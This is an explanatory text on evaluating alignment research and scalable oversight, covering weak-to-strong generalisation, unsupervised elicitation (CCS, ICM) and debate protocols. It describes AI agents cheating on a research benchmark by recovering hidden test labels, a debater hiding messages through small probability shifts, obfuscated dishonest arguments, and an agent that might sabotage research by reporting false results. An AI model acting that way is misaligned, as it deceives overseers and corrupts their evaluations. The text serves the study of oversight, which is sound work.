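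Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some work, the main question is whether a number improved, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. In "normal science", people can test ideas by experiment or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, people have to reach a verdict before they can do either, so they rely on thinking and argument. Much of philosophy is like this. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense, because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

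Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research, such as training a model on insecure code and studying how its behaviour changes, as normal science. The problem of the vault and the diamond began as conceptual research, and the judgment that a body of evidence makes a system safe enough to release is at least partly conceptual. Carlsmith is most worried about evaluating conceptual work, because people have a poor record of settling conceptual questions and alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is good.

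One response is to examine how the work was produced as well as the work itself. A reader can judge a string theory textbook by working through its arguments, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation. A reader who can't follow the arguments can consider the authors' reputations and the peer review, which is process-focused evaluation. Most judgments combine the two. A detective may believe Bob's detailed alibi partly because Bob seems incapable of inventing one so consistent. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence coming from a superintelligence, which could more easily invent it.

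Leike's claim that people can evaluate alignment research more easily than they can do it is weaker when an AI system does the research. Scientists review colleagues' papers reasonably well partly because they can usually assume that the colleagues were trying to get things right. A code review that catches honest mistakes may miss a bug that the programmer hid on purpose. Reviewers have less reason to assume that an AI system is trying to get things right, especially if it was trained to win their approval, so they would need to be better at judging its output.

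Process-focused evaluation of an AI system could include examining its internals and studying how its behaviour carries over from easier tasks to harder ones that people can still check, as in experiments where a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Both kinds of evidence are unreliable if the system deliberately manipulates them. Setting that danger aside, Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic. AI systems could first automate experimental work, then use it to improve the methods for evaluating conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test whether a method helps people find them. The first systems would also only have to match the best human researchers, and philosophers often agree on which arguments are good even when they disagree about the conclusion.

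Others hope that developers won't need to evaluate such work directly, because models trained on a wide enough range of checkable tasks will also do well on the rest. Bowkis and colleagues trace this view to *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), an interview with Anthropic's chief executive. One argument for it is that models already write well, although no program can check whether prose is good. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can judge prose reliably, so developers can train on human ratings of it. Good writing is therefore little evidence that skills will carry over to tasks where human ratings are wrong.

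They also consider a narrower version, in which a model learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it will become good at designing new ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model will learn to predict a flawed measure. Nobody could find this out by scoring its new tests, because people can't score them.

The proofs of 2026 show how capable AI systems have become on tasks that can be checked. Some of this ability plausibly carries over to tasks that people cannot check, but ability alone doesn't determine how a model will use it. A model that can find subtle gaps in a proof might also find them in a safety argument, or it might write a safety argument whose gaps reviewers miss. Carlsmith accepts that skills learned on checkable tasks may eventually carry over well enough, but warns that developers might first have to build much more powerful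 systems, with a greater risk of scheming.

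## Generalising from the labels that exist

Suppose raters can reliably judge the careers assistant's comments on two-page contracts but not on 80-page ones. The developer could train the assistant only on short contracts and rely on it to treat long ones the same way. This depends on generalisation, meaning how a trained model behaves on cases unlike those in its training data. In the crudest version, which Leike described in 2024, developers collect ordinary human feedback, train on it and hope that the model has learned what people value.

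The bet is plausible because a model that has read a vast amount of text has probably already learned what a harmful clause looks like, so the labels only have to pick out that concept. The risk is that the labels also fit another concept, such as "whatever a rater would approve", which the human simulator learned in the vault example.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

To study the bet before models outstrip people, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small model stand in for the human and a large model for the more capable system. They compare three models:

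- The weak supervisor is a small model trained on true labels. It then labels new examples, with many mistakes.
- The strong student is a large model trained on the weak supervisor's labels.
- The strong ceiling is the same large model trained on true labels, which shows what it is capable of.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

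$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

In one experiment, an old image classifier, AlexNet, labeled 56.6% of test images correctly. A stronger vision model scored 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9%, its ceiling, after training on true ones. Its performance gap recovered (PGR) is therefore 7.6/18.3, or 41.5%. A higher PGR doesn't necessarily mean a better model. A smaller model trained on AlexNet's labels reached only 60.7%, but its PGR was 57.8% because its ceiling was just 63.7%.

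The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute varied by a factor of about ten million.

| Task | PGR from simply training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confident disagreement, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
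| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Training a series of models, each supervising a slightly larger one |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student on the replies without the preferences, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The method for confident disagreement trains the student on a weighted average of the weak label and the student's own answer, after rounding that answer to yes (1) or no (0). Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, but the student's answer rounds to yes. If the student's answer has a weight of 75%, the training target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%. The student can then keep its answer, which helps if it is usually right when the two disagree.

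The chatbot task had the worst results, and it is the closest to RLHF because it trains a reward model. Leike takes this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale to models that are smarter than their raters. He calls this reasoning by analogy, not proof, because small models differ from people.

### Imitated errors and leaked knowledge

Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited weak labels, a student trained simply to fit them should copy the supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, and the PGR should fall to zero. More weak labels would then make the student worse. They saw signs of this when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, whose accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language benchmarks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 points, but finding that moment requires true labels.

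The kind of errors in the labels matters as well as the number. When Burns and colleagues trained a student model on labels with random errors, it became much more accurate than the labels, since random errors contain no pattern to learn. A student trained on equally accurate labels with errors it could easily predict barely improved on them.

In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. This encouraging result may not hold when people are the supervisors, because language models have had far more training in predicting people's mistakes than a small model's.

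Another caveat is that the student's pretraining text probably included questions much like those in the benchmarks, with people's answers. Nobody has written down answers that are beyond human ability, so these may be harder to draw out. The image experiment partly addresses this concern, because the student had learned from images without any labels and still did much better than AlexNet.

### AI agents that optimise the measure

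Since PGR is a single number, AI agents can work on raising it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The task was again to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

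One of their simpler methods, with a PGR of 0.68, first trained the student on the half of the examples where the supervisor was most confident, then more gently on all of them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, applied to new tasks without redesign, achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second best achieved 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. The researchers also took a method that had achieved a PGR of 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. It gained half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect the gain was small because they did not draw out the model's own judgments well enough.

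The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers predicted. On mathematics, one skipped the supervisor and chose the most common answer to each problem. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some recovered hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. But methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the separate, harder test sets, so a test on unfamiliar problems would not have exposed them.

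Even the honest methods came from agents that could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server holding the true labels. No such server exists for the 80-page contracts, so the agents would have to develop a method on other tasks, and the developer would have to trust that it also works on the contracts.

In a later study, Anthropic had agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, measured by safety benchmarks. The agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Benchmark scores are proxy labels, but the improvement also showed up in a separate audit that used longer conversations.

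### Training on easy cases

Easy-to-hard generalisation means training a model on correctly labelled easy cases and relying on it to do well on hard ones. With contracts, for example, only the short ones have labels, and those labels are good. The weak supervisors, by contrast, made mistakes on all kinds of examples.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that, on hard test questions, training on easy questions gave 70–100% of the benefit of training on hard ones. Training on easy questions can even give better results when labels for hard ones are noisy or expensive. But the benefit may start to shrink when the test questions are much harder than the training questions.

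Burns and colleagues saw such a decline in chess, where puzzles have difficulty ratings like those of human players. Models trained on puzzles rated below about 1200 often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, the training made no difference or made performance slightly worse.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are more pessimistic. They rated the difficulty of the questions in six benchmarks using the results of thousands of language models. They used the formula that reward models use for raters' preferences, replacing the two replies' scores with a model's ability and a question's difficulty. They then divided each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. The models improved mostly on nearby levels, and training sometimes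 made them worse on distant ones.

One reason for the disagreement may be how researchers measure difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures, such as school grade, had little to do with what models find difficult. The "easy" questions in earlier studies may therefore have included many that were hard for models. That would make those studies weaker evidence about questions hard for models, but the bet is about questions hard for people to judge. A model trained on contracts that people find easy may still get practice with things it finds hard.

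The training method may matter too. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on simple planning problems helped with more complex ones under every method except plain fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning worked best. Kordi and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding that reward models can generalise from easy to hard problems even when models trained to write the answers may not.

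### Answers that are consistent with one another

Some methods use no labels for the task and instead look for answers that fit together. In 2022, Collin Burns and three co-authors introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It turns each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and trains a probe on the model's activations. The probe gives the statements probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. These should add up to one, and they shouldn't both be a half, so CCS minimises

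$$(p^++p^--1)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

Probabilities of 90% and 10% give a penalty of 0.01. Two answers of 50% give 0.25, and two contradictory answers of 90% give 1.45.

The probe fits equally well if "true" and "false" are swapped throughout, so it doesn't identify which is which. In tests, researchers usually choose the direction that agrees better with the correct labels, so even this method relies slightly on labels.

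A more serious objection is that many things besides truth are consistent in this way. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that CCS did better than just asking the model on ten datasets. But Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that CCS can easily learn something else, such as whether a character in the prompt agrees with a statement. Suppose a question to the careers assistant mentions an enthusiastic recruiter. If the recruiter agrees with "yes", they disagree with "no", so a probe for the recruiter's opinion gets as low a penalty as a probe for the truth.

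Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, require the answers to fit together across many questions. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for a set of labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for the examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with a high value of

$$\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{ all the other labels})-\text{number of contradictions}$$

where the language model supplies the probabilities and $\alpha$ is a chosen weight. If the labels all reflect one concept that the model has learned, such as correct arithmetic, the model can predict each label from the rest. It could also do that if every label were "true", but then two different answers to the same sum would contradict each other.

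There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that is most likely according to the model, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally keeps one that lowers the score so that the search doesn't get stuck. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

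| Task | Trained on labels from outside the model | Trained on ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | Not reported |

The outside labels are true labels except in the third row, where they come from individual human raters. The last row is the most relevant to missing labels, because people got only about 60% right on that task and so couldn't have supplied good labels.

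Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, so they are themselves proxy labels.

ICM can find only concepts that already stand out to the model. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems where the "better" poem was the one that mentioned the sun, and it did no better than guessing. A careers assistant trained this way might similarly miss a user's unusual priorities. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that such methods can work because they favour behaviour that the pretrained model can describe concisely. The paper describes the whole process, including earlier training, as semi-supervised.

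The most coherent labels are not always the most accurate. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict survey answers for different groups of people. For the three groups with the worst results, adding human labels for the four least certain questions made the predictions less coherent but more accurate, by 33% for Nigeria.

Canavan and colleagues tested several methods, including CCS and a relative of ICM that needs less compute, on data designed to be more like real problems. When they added a note that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When they asked which political statements were factually correct, almost every method's answers matched the speakers' political leanings better than the facts.

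Another experiment tested whether malicious computer commands could be detected after training on examples that were at least 99% safe. Easy-to-hard training did best on this task. With a 70-billion-parameter model, a probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger ranked a safe example above a malicious one 87% of the time, while no other method exceeded 75%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the same probe reached only 67%.

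When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, the methods assigned about as much confidence to the opinions as to the maths. Combining methods helped in some tests but not reliably. The researchers did not test ICM itself or weak-to-strong training, so those might do better. They worry most that such failures would go unnoticed, because developers would use these methods where they have no labels to reveal a mistake.

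### The last step has no labels

All of these successes come from tasks with known answers. Nobody can calculate a PGR without them, because the strong ceiling is a model trained on true labels. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* acknowledges that it could test only on data that people had reliably labelled. As Bowkis and colleagues put it, developers can't directly measure generalisation to a task if they can't evaluate performance on it. So developers also have no label for whether the careers assistant's honesty carries over from short contracts to long ones.

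Tasks with labels may also be unusually favorable, because they tend to be ones that people understand and have written about. On these tasks, an honest model and a human simulator may score the same.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that a detailed understanding of generalisation could let developers predict how a model will do on tasks that nobody can evaluate. Physicists are similarly confident about the temperature at the centre of the Sun, which nobody has measured directly, because their theory also predicts things they can measure. Researchers could test a theory of generalisation by predicting PGRs before they look at the true labels, including for supervisors whose mistakes are easy to imitate. If the predictions stayed accurate as the gap between supervisor and student widened, developers could reasonably rely on them somewhat beyond the tested range.

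This seems right in principle, but no existing theory comes close. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors and finds that these limits depend mainly on the supervisor's quality and what the training rewards. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. A developer without true labels would still have to judge whether those assumptions hold. Burns and colleagues list as an open question why their students did so much better on language benchmarks than at predicting which replies people prefer.

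## How debate is meant to supply a verdict

A developer could try to make long contracts easier to judge, instead of trusting the careers assistant's honesty to carry over from short ones. Scalable oversight aims to do this by using AI help to let weaker judges supervise stronger systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed one such method. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater gains exactly what the other loses, and training strengthens whatever behavior wins.

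Suppose the question is whether the 80-page contract contains anything harmful. One debater, Alice, says it doesn't. The other, Bob, says clause 41 lets the company reclaim the user's signing bonus. Alice replies that clause 63 limits this to people dismissed for misconduct, and Bob points out that clause 63 applies only to managers. The user is not a manager, so Bob wins. The judge reads only those two clauses of the contract.

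The debate is short because it follows a single line of argument. Alice can't drop clause 63 and try another defence, since Irving and colleagues treat switching arguments as admitting defeat. The judge also shouldn't stop as soon as one side looks right, because the contract seemed harmless after Alice's reply. The debate ends when one side expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind.

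Neither debater has to defend a falsehood, because both may give the same answer. If honesty wins more often, training should make both debaters honest, and the assistant can then answer users without a debate. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard whether the claim holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

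### From a thousand numbers to one

Bob could point to the bad clause, but an error in a total has no obvious location. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. There are 172 primes up to 1,024. Suppose Alice says there are 173, and the judge has no time to count them. Alice must also give a count for each half of the range, say 97 and 76, and the judge checks that these add up to 173. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half the same way.

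| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | 76 | 75 |
| 2 | 769 to 1,024 | 38 | 37 |
| 3 | 769 to 896 | 20 | 19 |
| 10 | 851 | 1 | 0 |

After ten rounds, Alice has to claim that 851 is prime, which the judge can disprove by checking that 23 × 37 = 851. If Alice had said 172 and given true counts throughout, Bob would have had no false count to challenge. A range a billion times as long would need only about 30 more rounds.

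### What a weak judge could decide in theory

A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with such a program and give the debaters unlimited computing power. Alone, the judge can answer only questions that can be solved in polynomial time. If an AI system can suggest answers, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the earlier example of factoring 8,051.

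An opponent who can reply extends this much further. With replies to replies, the judge can decide whether

$$\exists x_0\;\forall x_1\;\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies ($x_1$), Alice has a statement $x_2$, and so on, until the judge $H$ accepts Alice's answer to the question $q$. If the number of statements can grow polynomially too, perfect play lets the judge decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, though it might need exponentially many steps.

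One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Nobody could examine every possible game, but if two perfect players disagree about the answer, they can play one game, and a novice can count the score to see who was right.

Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy, since real AI systems don't play perfectly and people are less reliable than programs. The result shows that a judge can decide questions beyond its own computing power if the debaters are strong enough.

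### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the counting game, Bob had to know which half of the range contained the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that a dishonest debater can often make this impossible. It calls the result an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither can find the false step.

One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test proves that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, and no published method could find them in a reasonable time. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't reliably tell which without being able to factor the number. So he guesses which range to challenge,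 and Alice divides that range in the same way. After many rounds, the judge almost always ends up checking a small range that contains no factors.

Bob could present the proof behind the quick test instead. Alice could then object that it must contain an error that is hard to locate. The judge now has two long arguments, each disputed by someone who can't name the faulty step. If each argument has 1,000 steps and Alice's has a single false one, checking one random step of an argument would find an error in Alice's once in 1,000 debates and never in Bob's. For a 50% chance of telling the arguments apart, the judge would have to check 500 steps.

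Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because Bob might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. They were more worried by debates between people about physics problems, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying.

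The debater picks a claim that would support their answer if the judge accepted it. The claim is probably true if the answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then picks another claim to support that one in the same way, and so on. Eventually they are either defending something true or have collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

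Honest arguments can look much the same. In the examples Barnes and Christiano give, one honest argument already had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim. Experts may also know an answer from long experience but have no short argument a layperson could follow.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only two kinds of argument. The first kind is short enough for the debaters to search completely. The second kind can fail only if it contains many flaws, so random checks would probably find one.

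### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) develops the first option. Alice writes out the complete argument, for example a note on every clause of the contract explaining why that clause is harmless. Bob reads all of it and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Obfuscation no longer works, because Bob can check every step with about as much effort as Alice spent writing them.

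The method is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with only slightly more computation than the full argument requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. To catch inconsistencies, the rules allow cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without seeing one another's answers.

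The debate rules also allow for human judges who disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out because its method is flawed. Alice must estimate what share of people would agree with that decision, say three quarters. If Bob objects, the developer asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

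Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long argument. The proof therefore assumes that changing each judgment's probability by at most some amount changes the final answer's probability by at most $K$ times that amount. The number of ratings needed to settle a dispute grows with $K^2$. With the constants in the published protocol, it is about 20 million when $K=1$. Such constants are often much larger than necessary, but "a constant number of judgments" can still be a very large number.

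The main limitation is that the complete argument must exist, be short enough to write out, and consist of steps that careful people could check. That requirement is reasonable for an 80-page contract, which an AI system can read in full. To count the primes below a trillion, Alice would have to write something about each number, whereas the counting game needs only about 40 rounds. The debaters must also predict human judgments very accurately.

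### Probabilities in place of objections

Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, takes the second option and still narrows the debate to smaller claims. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a claim for which Bob's probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until it reaches one that people can judge.

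Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true claim, for which Bob is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she uses the same trick on that claim, Bob will probably be wrong by only about one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gets very little for an argument that confuses both debaters. Bob can't give arbitrary probabilities, because Alice also gets a reward for predicting mismatches between his probability for a claim and his probabilities for its parts.

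This makes life harder for an honest Alice, since Bob can now defeat a good argument by doubting many parts of it slightly. The protocol therefore requires arguments to be stable. Suppose each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong. The argument is $\rho$-stable if

$$P(\text{wrong conclusion}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

however the errors are related. A small $\rho$ means that a few doubtful parts can't overturn the whole.

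Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. If 66 do, at least 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and $\rho$ is about 4. If only 50 do, one error is enough, and $\rho$ is 50. When every part must be true, as in an ordinary proof, $\rho$ equals the number of parts.

If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim correctly, she earns a positive average reward by being honest, whatever Bob does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every dishonest strategy Alice might use, Bob has a response that leaves her almost no reward for wrong answers, averaged over many questions. When a true claim has only unstable arguments, Alice will usually lose, and the protocol will fail to confirm the claim. This is safer than confirming a false one. The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in an earlier version's definition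 of stability.

Alice can use only a few sub-claims at a time, because the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ sub-claims per level, which is about a billion when $q=10$. The reward guaranteed to an honest Alice also shrinks quickly with depth. With $\rho=4$ and five levels of splitting, it is only 1/4,096 on average, while as much as 1 can be at stake in the last round. Random variation might make such a small reward hard to detect during training.

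### Checking a piece at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits the claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, and the debate continues with that part. Bob needs to know how the conclusion depends on the parts, but not which parts are false.

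Suppose Alice claims that 66 of the 99 papers support a conclusion when fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 claims are then false, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one. More generally, the chance is at least $1/\rho$ at each level, with Bob favoring the parts that matter most. Over $d$ levels,

$$P(\text{Alice loses}) \ge \frac{1}{\rho^d}$$

With $\rho=4$ and five levels, a single debate has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a false claim, but about 3,100 repetitions would expose it with 95% probability. Checking every branch would require checking 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, final claims.

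This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, while in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking people questions.

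The requirement rules out some ordinary claims, such as "This contract contains nothing harmful." That claim is true only if all 80 pages are harmless, so $\rho$ is 80 and a random check is no better than opening the contract at a random page. A claim that the contract contains a harmful clause is easy to support, because one such clause is enough. To support a claim that something is absent, the developer would do better to use the 2023 method and have Alice explain every page.

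### The judge's time and the rest of the transcript

Even when the debaters write a great deal, the judge may need to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict. Suppose a computation consists of $s$ simple operations, each with two inputs. Alice writes down every result, and Bob points to a mistake. The judge reads its location, the result Alice gave and the two inputs, which takes

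$$\log_2 s+3$$

bits in total. That is about 33 bits for a billion operations. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits needs to grow only with the logarithm of the question's length. This result assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. A bit is also an odd measure of human effort, since a yes-or-no question about a clause can take a lawyer all afternoon.

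Even when the verdict is correct, debaters can influence the judge in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and Alice proves this honestly, but she chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. The careers assistant might find a real problem in a contract but choose examples that also make the user distrust the employer.

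Holland and colleagues study how Alice could send a hidden message in the 2023 protocol by shifting each probability she states slightly up or down. Each shift is too small for Bob to challenge, but over many rounds the shifts can reveal a lot while barely changing Alice's chance of winning. A partial remedy is to let Bob also challenge a shift that persists across several rounds. Averaging over 100 rounds would reveal steady shifts a tenth as large as those a single round can reveal. This gives the judge more work, and the proof covers only messages sent by shifting probabilities. An assistant that chooses which true facts to mention may be much harder to catch.

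### Where the last step has a label

All these protocols need the judge to decide the last small step correctly. A lawyer can label the claim that clause 63 of an 80-page contract applies only to managers, even if nobody can label the claim that the whole contract is harmless. Debate thus requires a label only for the smaller question, which a person may be able to answer.

If judges make mistakes on some small questions, debaters have a reason to steer towards those questions. A judge who is wrong about only 1% of possible last steps could therefore be wrong in far more than 1% of debates. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their results extend to judges who answer some questions wrongly. Irving and colleagues also point out that people tend to assess arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. They suggest training judges, finding out which questions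 people judge badly, or using several judges, though the judges may all share some errors.

Debate is best suited to labels that are missing because the whole task is too hard to judge. The user with the job offer can't assess the new employer's drug research, but two debaters might narrow their disagreement to whether a trial measured survival or only tumor size, which the user could check in the report. Debate would help less if an expert distrusted the drug because of a hunch formed over twenty years.

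A debate about a future outcome may end at a step nobody can check. Debaters could establish that the employer has enough cash for eight months, but the judge can't look up whether investors will then provide more. Irving and colleagues compare this to debating a coin toss whose result is never revealed. Debate could still improve the reasoning behind a forecast, and the developer could score that forecast later. But if the user turns the job down, nobody will ever learn how taking it would have turned out. The debaters could only argue about indirect evidence, such as how similar people fared in a randomised trial.

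The same is true of what an AI system would do if it had the power to cause a catastrophe. In the earlier examples, a debater might spot the telltale file name or the assumption shared by the ten papers, but neither discovery would show how the system would behave if the danger were real.

When people disagree about values, debate can resolve factual confusion. For the user whose better job is far from a parent who needs care, the debaters could establish how often the user could visit and what professional care would cost. But two judges might accept every fact and still disagree about what the user owes the parent. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

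### A safety case built on debate

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing a system will be safe where its developer plans to use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, typically for 12 hours at a time, after which the company resets the data centre. The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgments.

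The argument consists of four claims: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, playing well means giving correct answers nearly all the time, continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use, and the remaining errors are tolerable in that setting. These claims depend on several assumptions.

| Assumption | What could support it |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't hide good moves to stop training from reinforcing them | Only early ideas exist, probably including new tools for examining the model's internals |
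| Obfuscated arguments don't win | A proof for the debate protocol, such as the one for prover-estimator debate |
| Human judgments are good enough | Trial debates, including some on questions with known answers |
| Arguments are stable | Nothing yet, though if this fails, the protocol should give no answer instead of a false one |
| A few errors can't cause a disaster | The isolated data centre, regular resets and continued training |

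Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from this sketch. They expect getting good human judgments to be one of the hardest parts, because judges can share biases. Judges' accuracy in mathematics may also be weak evidence of their accuracy on questions without an answer key.

Missing labels are also a problem within the argument, because Buhl and colleagues have no correct answers to compare the agent's answers with. Instead, they compare debate with an imaginary process that spells out every argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges assess every branch. They have to assume that this process would usually reach the truth. It might not if a misleading argument used the same word in different senses on different branches and nobody compared the branches. Cross-examination could catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

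The last assumption limits where the argument applies. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets, and debate keeps its error rate at 1%, which allows ten errors. Buhl and colleagues assume the errors could be as harmful as possible and part of one coordinated plan, so the company would have to show that no ten actions could cause a disaster. That may be possible in an isolated data centre, but not for an agent that can do irreversible harm with a single action.

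## What experiments on debate have found

Buhl and colleagues' argument depends on judges reaching good verdicts, which researchers can test on questions with known answers. They usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single AI adviser argues to the judge unopposed. In many early experiments, the advisers could read a long text hidden from the judge. Khan and co-authors found in 2024 that debate helped judges in this setting. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrank when judges could read the text too, so the debaters may mainly have been finding the right passages. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also from 2024, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate still beat consultancy, but without a hidden text it did not consistently beat letting the judge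 answer alone.

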